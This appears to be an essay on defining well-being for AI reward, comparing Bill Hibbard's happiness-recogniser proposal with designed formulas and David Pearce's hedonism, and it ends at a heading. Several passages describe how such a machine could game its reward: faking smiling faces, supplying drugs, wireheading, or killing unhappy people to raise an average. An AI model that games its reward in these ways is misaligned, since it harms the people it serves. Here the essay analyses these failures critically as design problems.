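# Defining human well-being: people's own expressed happiness or a designed formula

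## The choice between a formula and people's own happiness

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Governments, charities and designers of intelligent machines that aim to promote it need a way to tell when a person has more or less of it. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) wrote that people could either try to design "a complex formula" for well-being or let each person express their own well-being in their happiness. He preferred happiness as the measure that "best values human freedom".

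A designed formula here means an explicit rule that turns facts about a person's life (income, health, friendships, years of schooling) into a score. Someone other than that person writes the rule. Self-expressed happiness is the happiness a person shows in their face, voice or behaviour, or reports to others.

Hibbard came to the subject from computing. He joined the Space Science and Engineering Center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1978, according to the alumni magazine *On Wisconsin*. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, introduces him as an emeritus senior scientist there and the principal author of the visualisation programs Vis5D and VisAD. In his 2008 article, Hibbard's worry was political. He thought machines and people with enhanced brains may become far more intelligent than everyone else, and he saw little in existing law or custom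 that would make them care about those they had left behind. He proposed a new social contract under which a mind may have much more than human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

Hibbard had made the same choice in nearly the same words in an earlier paper. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) cites only his own book, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), in support of it. The 2008 version adds a second reference, "Pearce 1998". This is *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto by David Pearce, a British philosopher and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to remake human bodies and minds). It opens with the prediction that nanotechnology and genetic engineering will rid the living world of unpleasant experience. Hibbard gave only the address of the manifesto's table of contents on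 the website HedWeb, so it is hard to tell which part of his sentence he wanted Pearce to support. Pearce certainly thinks that happiness is what matters, but it does not follow from this that each person's well-being should be judged by their own expressions.

In both versions, Hibbard quickly narrows "happiness" to expressions of long-term life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. In 2005 he contrasted this with "immediate pleasure", citing what the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl called the paradox of hedonism, that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while people whose lives have a purpose outside their own pleasure do. In 2008 he contrasted it with "short-term euphoria" and left Frankl out. A person can be in a good mood while dissatisfied with their life, or the reverse, so it matters a good deal which of the two is measured.

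### Reward

For Hibbard, the choice between a formula and expressed happiness is a choice of what to reward a machine for, because he expected intelligent machines to learn by reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out behaviours, receives a number (the reward) for how well each turned out, and shifts towards the behaviours that bring more reward. Hibbard divides such a learner into four parts: the values it tries to raise or lower, an algorithm that learns behaviour from those values, a model of the world, and a discount rate. The model lets the learner trace cause and effect, as when a chess player works out which earlier move lost the game. The discount rate sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value; if the multiplier is 0.99, it keeps about 90%.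 Hibbard thinks that human brains learn in much the same way, with food, pain and offspring among the values that evolution gave them. A machine's designer chooses its values, and can debate which to choose before anyone knows how to build the other parts.

### What might make a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" more narrowly than "a good life", to mean only how well a person's life goes for that person. Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines a student, Korva, who gives up meat because she has come to believe that factory farming is wrong. She enjoys her meals less, her health suffers, and she sees less of her friends and family, who tease her. If her moral view is right, her life is morally better than if she had kept eating meat without worrying about it, but she is worse off.

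Most philosophers work with three families of theory about what well-being consists in, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry credits to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Michael Plant (2025) borrows the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a struggling artist who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but is convinced that life as a painter goes better than life as an accountant would. If the artist would in fact be happier as an accountant, the theories differ on which life would be better for the artist.

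Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it. For the early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, the worth of an experience depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted, and a life went better the more pleasure and the less pain it held. Suppose an artist would have more pleasure and less pain as an accountant. On this view, life as an accountant would be better for the artist, even if the artist disagrees. The artist's opinion matters only if holding it is itself pleasant or painful.

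Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and their verdict on the artist depends on which wants they count. One version adds up every desire according to its strength. The artist wants to paint, but also wants the rent paid, a warm room and an occasional sale, and if enough of these wants are frustrated, accountancy could come out as the better life. Parfit argued against adding up desires with a case in which someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always have. Your total of satisfied desires rises every day, but hardly anyone would say your life had improved. A desire theorist can avoid this result by counting only "global" desires, those about one's life as a whole. The drug then doesn't improve your life, because you don't want to be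 an addict, and the artist's desire to be an artist counts in favour of painting.

People's desires can be a poor guide to their well-being when they know little about the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who can remain a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no conception of the work outside, yet his life might have gone better for him there. Some desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if fully informed. This addresses the monk's case but moves the theory away from what the person has actually expressed.

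Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people in themselves, including things other than pleasure or satisfied desire. The lists usually include knowledge and friendship, and may include pleasure. The artist's achievement would count in favour of painting and the artist's misery against it. Which career is better depends on the numerical weight given to each good relative to the others, and a bare list does not include weights. Much of the work of designing a formula is choosing them. Critics find such lists élitist because they seem to count things as benefits to people who neither want nor enjoy them. A list theorist can answer by adding autonomy to the list, or by counting the other goods only when the person wants or enjoys them.

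Life satisfaction is often treated as a fourth theory. Social scientists usually measure it by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" and taking an answer from 0 to 10. Judging by their own account, the artist would give a higher number as a painter, so this theory implies that they are better off painting. Plant argues that the theory is not really new, because its implications are the same in every case as those of the desire theory that counts only global desires. He also objects that researchers call life satisfaction "happiness", which ordinarily means a feeling. One of them, John Helliwell, explained that the more exact term "subjective wellbeing" lacks the "convening power" of "happiness". Hibbard also moves from happiness to life satisfaction in his sentence, but he marks the change with the words "to be more precise".

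### Three questions in one sentence

Hibbard's preference for expressed happiness combines three questions that could be answered separately: what well-being is, who has the authority to say how someone is doing, and what quantity an institution or machine should try to increase.

When philosophers ask what well-being is, they are asking what is good for a person in itself, not what merely leads to it. Heathwood tests possible answers by imagining each one without its usual effects. If someone wins the lottery and immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, the win seems to have done them no good, so its value must lie in what money normally brings. Happiness does better on this test. In Heathwood's example, a man wakes briefly from a coma, is glad to see his family in the room, then sinks back and dies. Heathwood is inclined to say, without great confidence, that those moments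 were good for him. Hibbard offers no argument of this kind. In 2005 he noted that psychologists disagree over the best definition of well-being, and added that they are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction. That claim is too hasty, because a hedonist cares about life satisfaction only as a cause or sign of pleasant experience, and would disregard it wherever it did not go with pleasant experience.

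Hibbard's stated reason, freedom, concerns people's authority over their own lives. Being an authority on how one feels is different from having authority over the standard by which one's life is judged. The artist may be the best witness to their own misery, but a hedonist can fully accept that testimony and still conclude that the artist chose the wrong career. Plant argues that hedonism does not let people decide what makes their lives go well, because it holds that happiness is good for them whatever they think of it. A machine that went by the artist's face and voice would likewise accept the artist's evidence but overrule the artist's judgement. If the aim is to respect freedom, then the most important part of Hibbard's sentence is the move from happiness to life satisfaction.

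Even if life satisfaction is the standard, a person's judgements of the same years can conflict. Plant describes a reformed hedonist who was happy and satisfied as a hard-partying student, became puritanical in old age, and now thinks those years went badly. Plant presents the freedom to change one's mind as part of the appeal of letting people decide, but anyone collecting these judgements would need a rule for choosing between them.

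A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, so it does not settle what an institution should try to raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also a strict liberal view that nobody may interfere with how they live. Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, use this gap to defend a position they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that respect for persons forbids a government to assume any theory of well-being, even a true one. It should instead promote what the people it means to benefit see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. This covers people's values, not every passing preference. Such a government would give weight to an artist's commitment to painting even if every minister privately believed in hedonism.

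The time each measure takes also matters. A life satisfaction question takes a respondent about thirty seconds. The Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score how each one felt, takes about forty minutes. Plant is sympathetic to hedonism and doesn't think well-being consists in life satisfaction, but he still thinks life satisfaction is worth measuring. The question is quick to answer, lets people judge by their own standards, and probably tracks well-being closely enough to serve as a proxy, much as economists have long used income.

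Heathwood describes a case in which a proxy for well-being diverges from well-being itself, which is where a proxy is least useful. A woman with a high-powered career judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, but from day to day she is some mixture of anxious, annoyed and exhausted. Heathwood then asks the reader to choose between a policy that improves people's daily experience without changing how they rate their lives and one that raises the ratings without changing daily experience. Hibbard's stated preference for life satisfaction would favour the policy that raises the ratings. But he also speaks of machines that learn to recognise human emotions, and such a machine would classify this woman as doing badly, based on the emotions she shows on an ordinary day. "Expressed happiness" covers both those emotions and her positive answer to a survey, so whoever sets the reward has to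 decide how much each of them counts.

Hibbard concedes that many details remain in how to define happiness and how to combine the happiness of many minds into the single value that a machine learns from. A machine that learns from an average would help different people than one that learns from a rule favouring the worst off. The rule cannot be chosen from people's expressions of their own happiness alone, so someone has to write it, even for a measure meant to let people speak for themselves.

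## Hibbard's case for letting people express their own well-being

Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, that intelligent machines should love all humans unconditionally. He defined this love as wanting people to be happy and to prosper, and he thought engineers could build it in two stages. They would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this recogniser into far more intelligent machines as the source of their reward, which would rise or fall as people looked and sounded happy or unhappy.

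Two years later he turned the idea into a draft law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce. In a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the recogniser by supervised learning, in which people label many examples and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The recogniser would therefore start out classifying voices as happy according to those experts' judgments.

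The 2001 column had also allowed machines to learn to predict measures of quality of life, "such as health and wealth", and treat those as values too. Someone would then have to write a formula that set how much a year of good health counts against a month of good mood. Hibbard left health and wealth out of his 2002 conference paper, and by 2005 he was presenting a formula as the option he rejected. From 2004 he also wanted the recogniser to keep learning from people, and in 2012 he admitted an error in the original idea and published a different design.

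### Why rules fall short

In his early papers, Hibbard argued against the alternative of giving machines a set of laws. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had proposed three for the robots in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard objected that every system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can resolve. The laws are no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, and the complexity of the cases will overwhelm human judges.

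He compared such laws to expert systems, programs meant to behave intelligently by following a fixed set of rules. He thought that approach had failed because the world is too complex for any fixed set. In the 2001 column he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and in 2008 he quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one. His solution was to give machines motives that leave them with no wish to get round such measures.

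This is a good argument against Asimov's laws, but a weaker one against a formula for well-being, because a formula can also serve as a reward. If a machine's reward is an index of health, income and friendship, then raising the index is its motive, and the index doesn't have to restrain a separate one. The point about complexity does carry over. Suppose the index gives points for time spent with friends. A novelist who has asked everyone to leave her alone until she finishes her book would score badly, and the designer would have to write an exception for her, and later an exception to that exception. A happiness recogniser needs no such exceptions, because it registers her mood whatever the cause.

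Still, the recogniser Hibbard described in 2001 was itself a fixed program, trained on a limited set of faces and voices. Expressions could mislead it, since people smile from embarrassment and cry at weddings. Kurzweil's remark applies to the recogniser too, and critics soon objected that a powerful machine could trigger it with artificial smiling faces.

In another message to the list, Hibbard (2003) gave a further reason for starting with faces and voices. He argued that a word such as "horse" means nothing to a machine until the machine connects it with the sight, sound and smell of horses, and that the same goes for "altruism". A value stated in words therefore cannot guide a machine's early learning, so something else has to reward that learning. He thought machine learning could already recognise emotions in faces and voices, or soon would. This argument counts against a formula with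 terms like "friendship" or "autonomy" in it, but not against one built from figures a machine can read directly, such as income. Language models have since weakened the argument, because they learn to use such words competently by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning begins.

### Trusting people to judge their own interests

Hibbard's other main argument is an analogy with voting. In the 2002 paper he wrote that democracy means trusting humans to be "the best judges of their own best interests", and that having a machine learn from human happiness means trusting them in the same way. Just as voters don't have to justify their choice to an official, nobody would have to justify being happy under his proposal. He added in 2003 that this keeps people "in the loop" of the machine's thinking. If people's values change over the generations, different things will make them happy and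 the reward will change too, whereas someone would have to rewrite a formula.

The analogy with voting is less convincing for faces than for words. A voter can think the choice over, and can pick a party that will leave them poorer because they believe in its cause. A face shows feelings whether or not the person means to show them, and it doesn't show what the person wants done about them. A woman grieving for her father might refuse a pill that would end her grief, even though a machine would detect from her face and voice that she is unhappy.

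Robin Lee Powell, a member of the mailing list, made a similar objection in 2006. He said he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would respond only to what makes them happy. Hibbard (2006) replied that people express their emotions through the whole way they live, and that what they say is a very important part of this. His measure would therefore include the grieving woman's refusal, but only as evidence about how she feels or will feel. If the machine predicted that she would be glad of the pill within a year, nothing in the reward would require it to respect her refusal. An election differs because the votes decide the result, even if an expert can predict that the voters will regret it.

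Hibbard also hoped that machines would change what people value. He expected them to learn that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones, and so to promote tolerance. Many people would welcome this, but it means the machines would not treat people's present judgement of their own interests as final, even though Hibbard's comparison with democracy implies that they should trust it.

### Making happiness last

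A machine that rewarded itself for every smile might learn to provide drugs or sweets. Hibbard was aware of this from the start, and in the 2002 paper he expected machines to balance immediate gratification against people's best long-term happiness. In 2005, he used his theory of mind to explain Frankl's paradox of hedonism. He thought people who chase immediate pleasure give short-term rewards too much weight and have inaccurate models of what will make them happy in the long run. A machine's designers could avoid both mistakes by giving it an accurate predictive model and a discount rate that puts heavy weight on the distant future.

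The discount rate can reverse a machine's decision. Suppose the machine can either raise someone's happiness to 9 out of 10 this month, which lowers it to 2 in each of the next four months, or keep it at 5 for all five months. If each month of delay halves the value of a reward, the first option is worth about 10.9 and the second about 9.7, so the machine chooses the first. If each month of delay reduces the value by only a tenth, the first is worth about 15.2 and the second about 20.5, so the machine chooses the second, provided that its model correctly predicts the four bad months.

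Hibbard thought a good model would supply most of what a designer might be tempted to write into a formula. In a message of 30 May, Hibbard (2003) compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother begins with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles and grows into a rich set of values about her as the baby learns. An intelligent machine would come to associate happiness with a loving family, enough food, exercise, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction. These items are predictions about what makes people happy, so although they closely resemble an objective list, the machine would drop any that turned out to be wrong for a particular person. Hibbard later asked for a model of what produces long-term happiness in each individual.

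However, a machine that adds up someone's moods, even over forty years, does not measure their life satisfaction. Heathwood's satisfied but exhausted career woman would still score badly. To measure her life satisfaction, the machine would have to look for her judgement of her life. Hibbard says in his 2005 paper that the predictive models and the discount rate can capture long-term life satisfaction. They can help a machine pursue it once a recogniser has identified it, but he says much less about how a machine would tell a satisfied face from a cheerful one.

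### Turning many people's happiness into one number

A machine that serves many people needs a rule for combining their expressed well-being. Hibbard warned as early as 2001 against averaging, the obvious choice, because a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Suppose three people's happiness levels are 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, for an average of 6. If the third person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8.5, though nobody is happier. To avoid this, Hibbard proposed in both the 2005 and 2008 papers to keep counting people after death, at the lowest possible value. Here that value is 0, so the average falls to about 5.7.

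| | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| All three alive | 6 | 1 |
| Third person dies and no longer counts | 8.5 | 8 |
| Third person dies and counts as 0 | 5.7 | 0 |

The remedy removes the incentive to kill, but it also settles some questions that people disagree about. It implies that death is at least as bad as any life, so a machine could never conclude that a dying patient in great pain was right to want to die. It also makes some lives more worth saving than others. The average falls from 6 to 3 if the person at 9 dies, but by only a third of a point if the person at 1 dies. As long as their scores would otherwise stay the same, the machine has nine times as much reason to save the happiest person as the unhappiest. Hibbard does not discuss this consequence, and it is hard to imagine he would have wanted it.

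Adding scores instead of averaging them would also remove the incentive to kill, without any special treatment of the dead, because the third person's death lowers the total from 18 to 17. But the machine could raise the total by creating more people, even very unhappy ones. In his 2006 message Hibbard asked for a rule, "such as by averaging", that gives the machine no motive simply to increase or reduce the number of people. Averaging only partly achieves this. A fourth person at 1 would lower the average from 6 to 4.75, but a fourth person at 10 would raise it to 7, so the machine would still gain by creating people happier than those already alive.

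### Priority for the least happy

Hibbard based his model for combining people's happiness on a mother's love. A mother values each of her children, he wrote in 2001, and "focuses her energy where it is needed". In 2005 he made this more definite by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. As Hibbard reads Rawls, they would distribute wealth to do the most for the worst off. Hibbard argued that people today are similarly ignorant about life after machines surpass human intelligence, and that machines should therefore try to maximise the happiness of the least happy.

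He also had a political reason, to prevent the tyranny of the majority. Suppose a hundred people all score 7, and oppressing one of them would lower that person's score to 1 and raise everyone else's to 8. The average would rise to 7.93. But the lowest score would fall to 1, so a machine that judged outcomes by the lowest score would leave that person alone.

Happiness is harder to redistribute than wealth, though. A government can always give a poor person money, but some people remain unhappy whatever anyone does for them. Hibbard calls them "inconsolably unhappy", and mentions physical and mental illness as causes. If the person at 1 is inconsolable, a machine that maximises the lowest score gets a reward of 1 whatever it does for the other two. It has no incentive to help them, and its reward would stay the same if the person at 9 fell to 2. Hibbard saw that such a machine might not serve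 other people at all and wrote that "this should be avoided", but he didn't say how. He hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console everyone.

His treatment of the dead makes the difficulty worse. If the dead count at the lowest possible value, 0, then after the first death the lowest score stays at 0 whatever the machine does, and a machine that learned only from that score could learn nothing more. A designer could fix this by having the machine compare the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest are equal. But the machine would still put raising someone from 1 to 1.1 ahead of any help for the person at 8.

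The 2008 paper has a milder rule that gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. This deals with the inconsolable fairly well, because improvements in other people's lives still earn some reward. But Hibbard does not say how much more weight unhappiness should get. Suppose the machine can either raise the person at 1 to 2 or raise the person at 8 to 10. If all points count equally, it will help the happier person, who gains two points instead of one. If each point below 5 counts three times, it will help the unhappy one. The two options are equal at double weight, so the choice depends on whether the designer sets the weight above or below 2. The designer also has to choose the 5 that separates unhappiness from happiness. Triple weight makes the problem about saving lives less severe but does not solve it, because saving the person at 9 would still count about six times as much as saving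 the person at 1.

### Who settles the details

Hibbard did not think that programmers should make these choices. In 2005 he noted that people already fight politically over issues such as euthanasia and the distribution of wealth, and concluded that a political process must ultimately settle machine values. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had expected that without such a process, the organisations rich enough to build the most powerful machines would give them their builders' values, which means profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He complained that SIAI's guidelines left programmers or the machine to define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy builder could define them to suit itself.

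"Happiness" is open to the same complaint, which Hibbard's draft regulation partly addresses. Behaviour experts would train the recogniser, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of each design, and courts would settle disputes. In an earlier message, Hibbard (2003) said that the teachers of young machines should be well-adjusted people who have passed the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons. His proposal to let people speak for themselves would therefore depend on many officials, though all of them would answer to an elected government.

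Putting the combining rule to a vote would give everyone some say in it. But Hibbard wanted priority for the least happy partly as a protection against majorities, and a majority could vote that priority down. A constitution might prevent this if ordinary votes couldn't change the rule, but its drafters would then be writing a rule for people who had no say in it, including everyone born later.

### How much formula remains

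Hibbard's proposal avoids most of the decisions a designed formula requires about what makes a single life go well. Nobody has to decide how much a friendship is worth compared with a pay rise, or whether knowledge counts at all. This is an advantage because these decisions are the part of a formula most likely to impose one person's idea of a good life on another.

The rest of Hibbard's proposal relies a good deal on formulas. Someone has to choose the discount rate, the extra weight on unhappiness and the value assigned to the dead, and decide whose happiness counts. Hibbard included "all humans" in 2005 and "all other intelligent minds" in 2008. He also added a rule that a machine may take more computing power for itself only if it predicts a net gain in human happiness, which requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But most of these choices are not a reason to prefer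 a designed formula for well-being, because a government that scored each citizen's life by income and health would still have to combine the scores and would face the same problems with averages and deaths.

The recogniser is a bigger problem for Hibbard, because the freedom he claims for his measure depends on it. When Powell objected in 2006 that a machine could leave people's pleasure centres switched on, Hibbard answered that such people "do not satisfy most people's recognition" of long-term life satisfaction. People recognise it, he wrote, in those who are physically and socially active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and share intelligent conversation. The 2008 paper likewise says that machines should classify emotions by "the general human consensus". This standard gives a sensible result for someone wired up to permanent pleasure, but only by relying on other people's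 judgement. A hermit who is content to live alone, with no job and little conversation, lacks most of the signs on Hibbard's list. If most people did not recognise the hermit's contentment, the machine would classify the hermit as unsatisfied and try to help.

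## Pearce's case that happiness is a measurable state of the brain

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the manifesto Hibbard cited in 2008, David Pearce argues that happiness is a physical state of the brain, that science can in principle measure it, and that people should use drugs and genetic engineering to produce far more of it. He thinks it will one day be possible to read the hermit's contentment directly from the hermit's brain, in which case it wouldn't matter whether most people recognised it.

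Pearce wrote the manifesto in 1995. According to a note on HedWeb, only the later replies to objections in chapter 4, which he added one after another, are more recent. In chapter 3, Pearce expects scientists to map the human genome "within the next few years", but in the twenty-fifth reply he treats it as already decoded, so he wrote that reply in 2000 or later. That reply and the eleven after it are therefore probably later than 1998, the date in Hibbard's reference.

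### The hedonic treadmill

Pearce's plan starts from the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards a person's usual level after good or bad events. He compares the brain to a thermostat. When someone's mood rises, feedback in the nervous system brings it down, so the joy of lottery winners and newly-weds wears off. He thinks evolution built the brain this way because discontent helped our ancestors spread their genes, even though it was bad for them.

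Pearce calls the hope that better circumstances will make people lastingly happier "Peripheralism". To test it, he imagines virtual reality so good that everyone can have whatever surroundings and adventures they like. He predicts that people would soon take this for granted and become bored and anxious again. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he connects this to John Stuart Mill, who asked himself as a young man whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realised that he wouldn't.

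The virtual reality case is a prediction, so it can't count as evidence. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set Point*, an essay on the foundations of Pearce's argument, concludes that happiness research has not refuted the treadmill or the related idea that each person has a usual level of happiness, their set point. But *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that "adaptation" covers a range of different processes, and notes that researchers still debate how strong the evidence for it is. The differences between these processes matter because Pearce says better circumstances will never beat the treadmill. If people got used to a bigger house but never to constant noise, moving them somewhere quiet would do lasting good. Drugs and gene therapy might still help, but they wouldn't be the only remedies.

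The treadmill also affects the choice between a formula and expressed happiness. If people's happiness soon returns to its usual level, most things a government does for them will have little lasting effect on it. Some writers, including the economist Amartya Sen, see this adaptation as a reason to use more objective measures of welfare. Pearce instead keeps happiness as the goal and proposes changing the brain.

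### Raising the baseline

Pearce would begin with drugs. He considers iproniazid a better model than drugs like cocaine, which leave users feeling worse than before because the brain adjusts its receptors in response. Doctors gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed, and according to HedWeb the effect did not fade with continued use. Pearce denies that they were simply glad to be getting better, but he gives no comparison with patients who recovered on a different drug, so the story is weak evidence.

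Pearce wants future drugs to act slowly, because people binge on drugs that reward them at once. He suggests that crack cocaine would do much less harm if the rush came ten days after the dose. In the long run, he expects genetic engineering to replace drugs. Parents would choose genes that give their children a much higher set point for happiness, and the children would pass those genes on.

People would still have better and worse moods, which Pearce calls gradients of well-being. Suppose someone's mood now moves between −5 and 5, where anything below 0 is unpleasant. If every mood went up by 10, the range would run from 5 to 15. Burning a hand would still feel worse than not burning it, so the person would still learn to avoid the stove, but the burn would never feel unpleasant. In a later reply, Pearce admits that some kinds of judgement or self-examination might need real unpleasantness,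 and that fewer people would want his programme if they valued those highly enough.

His plan must also account for what people care about besides their mood. In the 1995 text he promises that everything people now enjoy will remain available and be at least as satisfying. According to a profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he considers the project compatible with many different values and things to be happy about. On this view, a chess player could have a higher set point and still love chess. Pearce (2026), in a new preface to a 2007 restatement of the project, says that the new gradations of well-being would preserve "all the functional richness of emotion". He also concedes that in 2007 he was perhaps too confident about how fast change would come.

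A treatment could preserve what emotions do and still change preferences that are very important to people. In a later reply on HedWeb, Pearce expects that once medicine has cured ageing, the planet will fill up and society will have to restrict births. He suggests that biotechnology could then "curb the craving to have children". A woman who had always wanted a child might take the treatment, stop wanting one and feel wonderful. A measure of her mood would show no loss, though before the treatment she might have seen the change as terrible.

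### Electrodes in the pleasure centres

Wireheading, the electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, would be the most direct way to raise someone's mood. Rats with electrodes there will press a lever for days, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce regards wireheading as a "legitimate lifestyle choice" in utilitarian terms, but he doesn't recommend it. His 2007 *Abolitionist Project*, on HedWeb, ranks it as the least socially plausible of three ways to end suffering, behind designer drugs and genetic engineering.

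Most of Pearce's reasons for preferring the other two options to wireheading are practical. People are snobbish about their pleasures and want to be happy about something. Wireheads would have no inclination to raise children, and a society of them could not go looking for suffering on other planets. These reasons don't imply that life goes badly for the wirehead. If well-being is how good someone feels, a contented wirehead has about as much of it as anyone can.

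Hibbard's answer to Powell showed that he would not count the wirehead as satisfied. A machine that used Hibbard's recogniser would therefore give the wirehead a low score, while one that measured pleasure in the brain would give a very high score.

### Value and the colour red

In chapter 2, Pearce argues that a scientist could measure value. He begins with colour. People can see red in a dream, when there is no red object in front of them. Someone in total darkness would see a red spot if a surgeon stimulated the right part of their cortex. Pearce concludes that redness, as people experience it, belongs to certain states of the brain. He assumes that experiences are brain states, and since brains are part of the physical world, redness must be too. On this view, a person who says "I'm seeing red" is either stating a fact about the world or lying.

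He then applies the same reasoning to value. Some experiences, such as hearing a piece of music, strike the person having them as valuable. Nothing outside the brain guarantees this, since the same piece may not move the same listener tomorrow. Nor is anything outside the brain strictly necessary, since the listener could dream the music. But the experience does require a certain pattern of firing neurons, so value, too, is a property of some brain states. It is subjective in the sense that someone has to experience it, but the fact that they experience it is as real as the fact that someone has toothache. If neuroscientists found the molecular pattern behind valuable experiences, they could measure how much value there was and produce more.

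To find the pattern, though, scientists would have to ask people which experiences were valuable. Behaviour alone is a poor guide. In a later reply, Pearce distinguishes a dopamine system for "wanting" from an opioid system for "liking", so a rat that keeps pressing a lever may crave the stimulation more than it enjoys it. Scientists would therefore have to calibrate their scanner against what people say about their feelings, even though Pearce thinks people are often wrong about them. After calibrating it on thousands of people, they might trust the scanner over any one person's report.

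The scanner would also need a scale for converting brain activity into happiness. Suppose it records 40 units of the relevant activity in one person and 80 in another. The second person may well be happier, but not necessarily twice as happy. If felt happiness grows with the square root of the activity, they are only about 1.4 times as happy. The choice of scale could change what a government should do. Suppose it can either raise one person from 0 to 80 units or raise two people from 0 to 40 each. If happiness is proportional to activity, the options are equally good. On the square-root scale, the first adds about 8.9 units of happiness and the second about 12.6, so the government should help the two people. Pearce doesn't say which scale is right, and the scanner's readings can't settle it.

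### Pearce's objections to his own theory

Pearce raises four objections to his own theory of value. The first is that someone who says slavery is wrong seems to be talking about slavery, not their own experience. The second is that if value judgements state facts, it is hard to see how they can conflict, because two contradictory statements can't both be true.

He answers both with a theory of perception, illustrated with a fable. In a rare sleep disorder, people act out their dreams because their muscles do not go limp. Pearce imagines a species that has this disorder and never wakes up. Natural selection favours those whose dreams match their surroundings, until the dreamers are building skyscrapers without ever perceiving one directly. He thinks waking life is much like this, with each brain running its own simulation of the world. On this view, the good and evil that people seem to find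 around them are features of that simulation. The critic and the defender of slavery don't contradict each other, because each is describing their own simulation.

This is hard to believe, because the two plainly disagree about what should happen to actual slaves. It also makes it hard for Pearce to say that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, including in minds he will never experience. If he can make true statements about other people's suffering, someone else can contradict them, and the conflict returns. He could reply that the sufferers' own experiences settle who is right. That is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the fable. Pearce grants that his account's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

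The third objection is that Pearce's view seems to make cruelty valuable when a fanatic sincerely values it. Hitler found persecuting Jews morally valuable, so if the experience of value is value, the persecution had some value. Pearce replies that Hitler made a mistake of fact. The horrors in his mind were real experiences, but he mistook them for properties of actual Jewish people, with catastrophic effects. Katz (2008) gives this kind of reply some support, noting that the idea of projecting value onto outward things may presuppose some real value to project.

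But the reply explains Hitler's hatred better than any satisfaction he took in acting on it. On Pearce's theory, a persecutor who finds the work deeply rewarding has an experience that really is valuable, and the happiness of enough such persecutors might seem to outweigh the suffering of a few victims. Pearce rules this out with a separate belief, negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering has moral value. He says that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. A scanner could not confirm this, because it is a judgement about how much one person's suffering should count against other people's happiness.

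The last objection is that people can value things that are not valuable. Pearce replies that it makes no sense to ask whether an experience someone finds really painful is really painful, and he thinks the same goes for an experience they find really valuable. This is his best reply, at least for pleasure. *Precis of The Feeling of Value* makes the similar point that cake is good only because of the experience of tasting it. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* goes further and argues that people get their basic ideas of good and bad from how experiences feel.

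Many philosophers would still say that Pearce has confused two kinds of property. Brax (2011), in *Hedonistisk naturalism*, recounts G. E. Moore's view that moral concepts are fundamentally different from concepts of natural things. A follower of Moore could agree that toothache hurts and still treat whether it is bad as a further question.

Even if Pearce is right about pain, it is not clear that value works the same way. Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, describes a view that would help Pearce, on which being beautiful is just looking good to someone, and beauty is therefore a form of pleasure. But Pearce says that some states are pleasant without being valued, and the reverse also seems possible. A woman grieving for her father may value her grief although it hurts, so she would score low on a scanner that measured pleasure but might score high on one that measured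 value. By the end of the chapter, Pearce claims only a prima facie case that producing more of what people value means producing more of what is valuable.

### How far the manifesto supports Hibbard

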